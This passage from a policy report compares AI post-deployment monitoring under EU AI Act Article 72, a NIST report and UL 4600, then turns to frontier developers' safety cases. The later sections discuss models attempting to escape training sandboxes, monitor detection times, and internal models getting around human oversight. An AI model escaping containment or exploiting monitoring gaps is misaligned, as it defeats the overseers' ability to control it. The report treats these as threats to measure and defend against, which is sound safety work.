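| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
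| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

A private company's system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 72 for years. The exemption gives its provider a reason to avoid major changes, which would help keep the operating data relevant to the current version. But the exemption could also discourage safety improvements.

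The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, to let companies adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This may make it harder for regulators to compare different companies' data. Providers may also have only three months between the guidance and the first deadline. Guidance on reporting serious incidents has also been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the amendment passed.

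Article 72 partly meets the six conditions. It requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life and to analyse the data they collect. It does not require them to measure how many failures they miss, so a company could comply and still have a record that shows no failures but proves very little. It also does not require an outsider to do the monitoring. However, for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the amendment lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises, examine records and order the company to keep its data. The Commission could go further in its guidance, for instance by recommending planted failures in the voluntary template.

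In the United States, the NIST report by Rao and colleagues describes problems but sets no requirements. It divides monitoring into functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts on society. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in its workshops, which left basic questions open, including who should monitor a system, how often, and how to balance automatic checks with human ones. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. UL 4600 is more demanding than either document in that it ties each indicator to a claim, but it was written for vehicles.

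### Safety cases at frontier developers

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. During research, the company trains models in sandboxes without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Once staff can use a model, OpenAI monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, the safeguards must also address misuse by customers. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

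Some of these safeguards resemble an indicator with an agreed response. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But if a monitor took six hours to notice a problem, the model would have run for six hours and 35 seconds, so a safety case also needs evidence about detection time.

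The containment tests could supply some of this evidence. When a developer instructs a model to try to escape a sandbox, the attempt is a kind of planted failure. If OpenAI records how many attempts succeed and how many its monitors detect, it can estimate how often the monitors detect that type of failure. The estimate would be less reliable for a model that tried to escape without instructions, because that model might use a different method.

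OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

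The requirement for a safety case before training continues is stricter than a requirement for one before release. It also makes the version problem worse, because training keeps changing the model. A developer could deal with this by repeating a fixed set of tests at regular points in the run and pausing when a result crosses a preset limit.

Much of the risk at this stage comes from models that the public can't use, so no customers can report failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under Californian and EU law, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. For internal models, the framework addresses the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Internal monitoring is nearly the only source of operating data for these models, and the company doing the monitoring also decides whether to continue.

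Outside assessors can reduce that conflict of interest. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These limits are reasonable where a report would reveal an unrepaired weakness. But because of them, a favourable report is evidence only about the systems within its scope, and readers need to know whether OpenAI removed anything that bears on the result.
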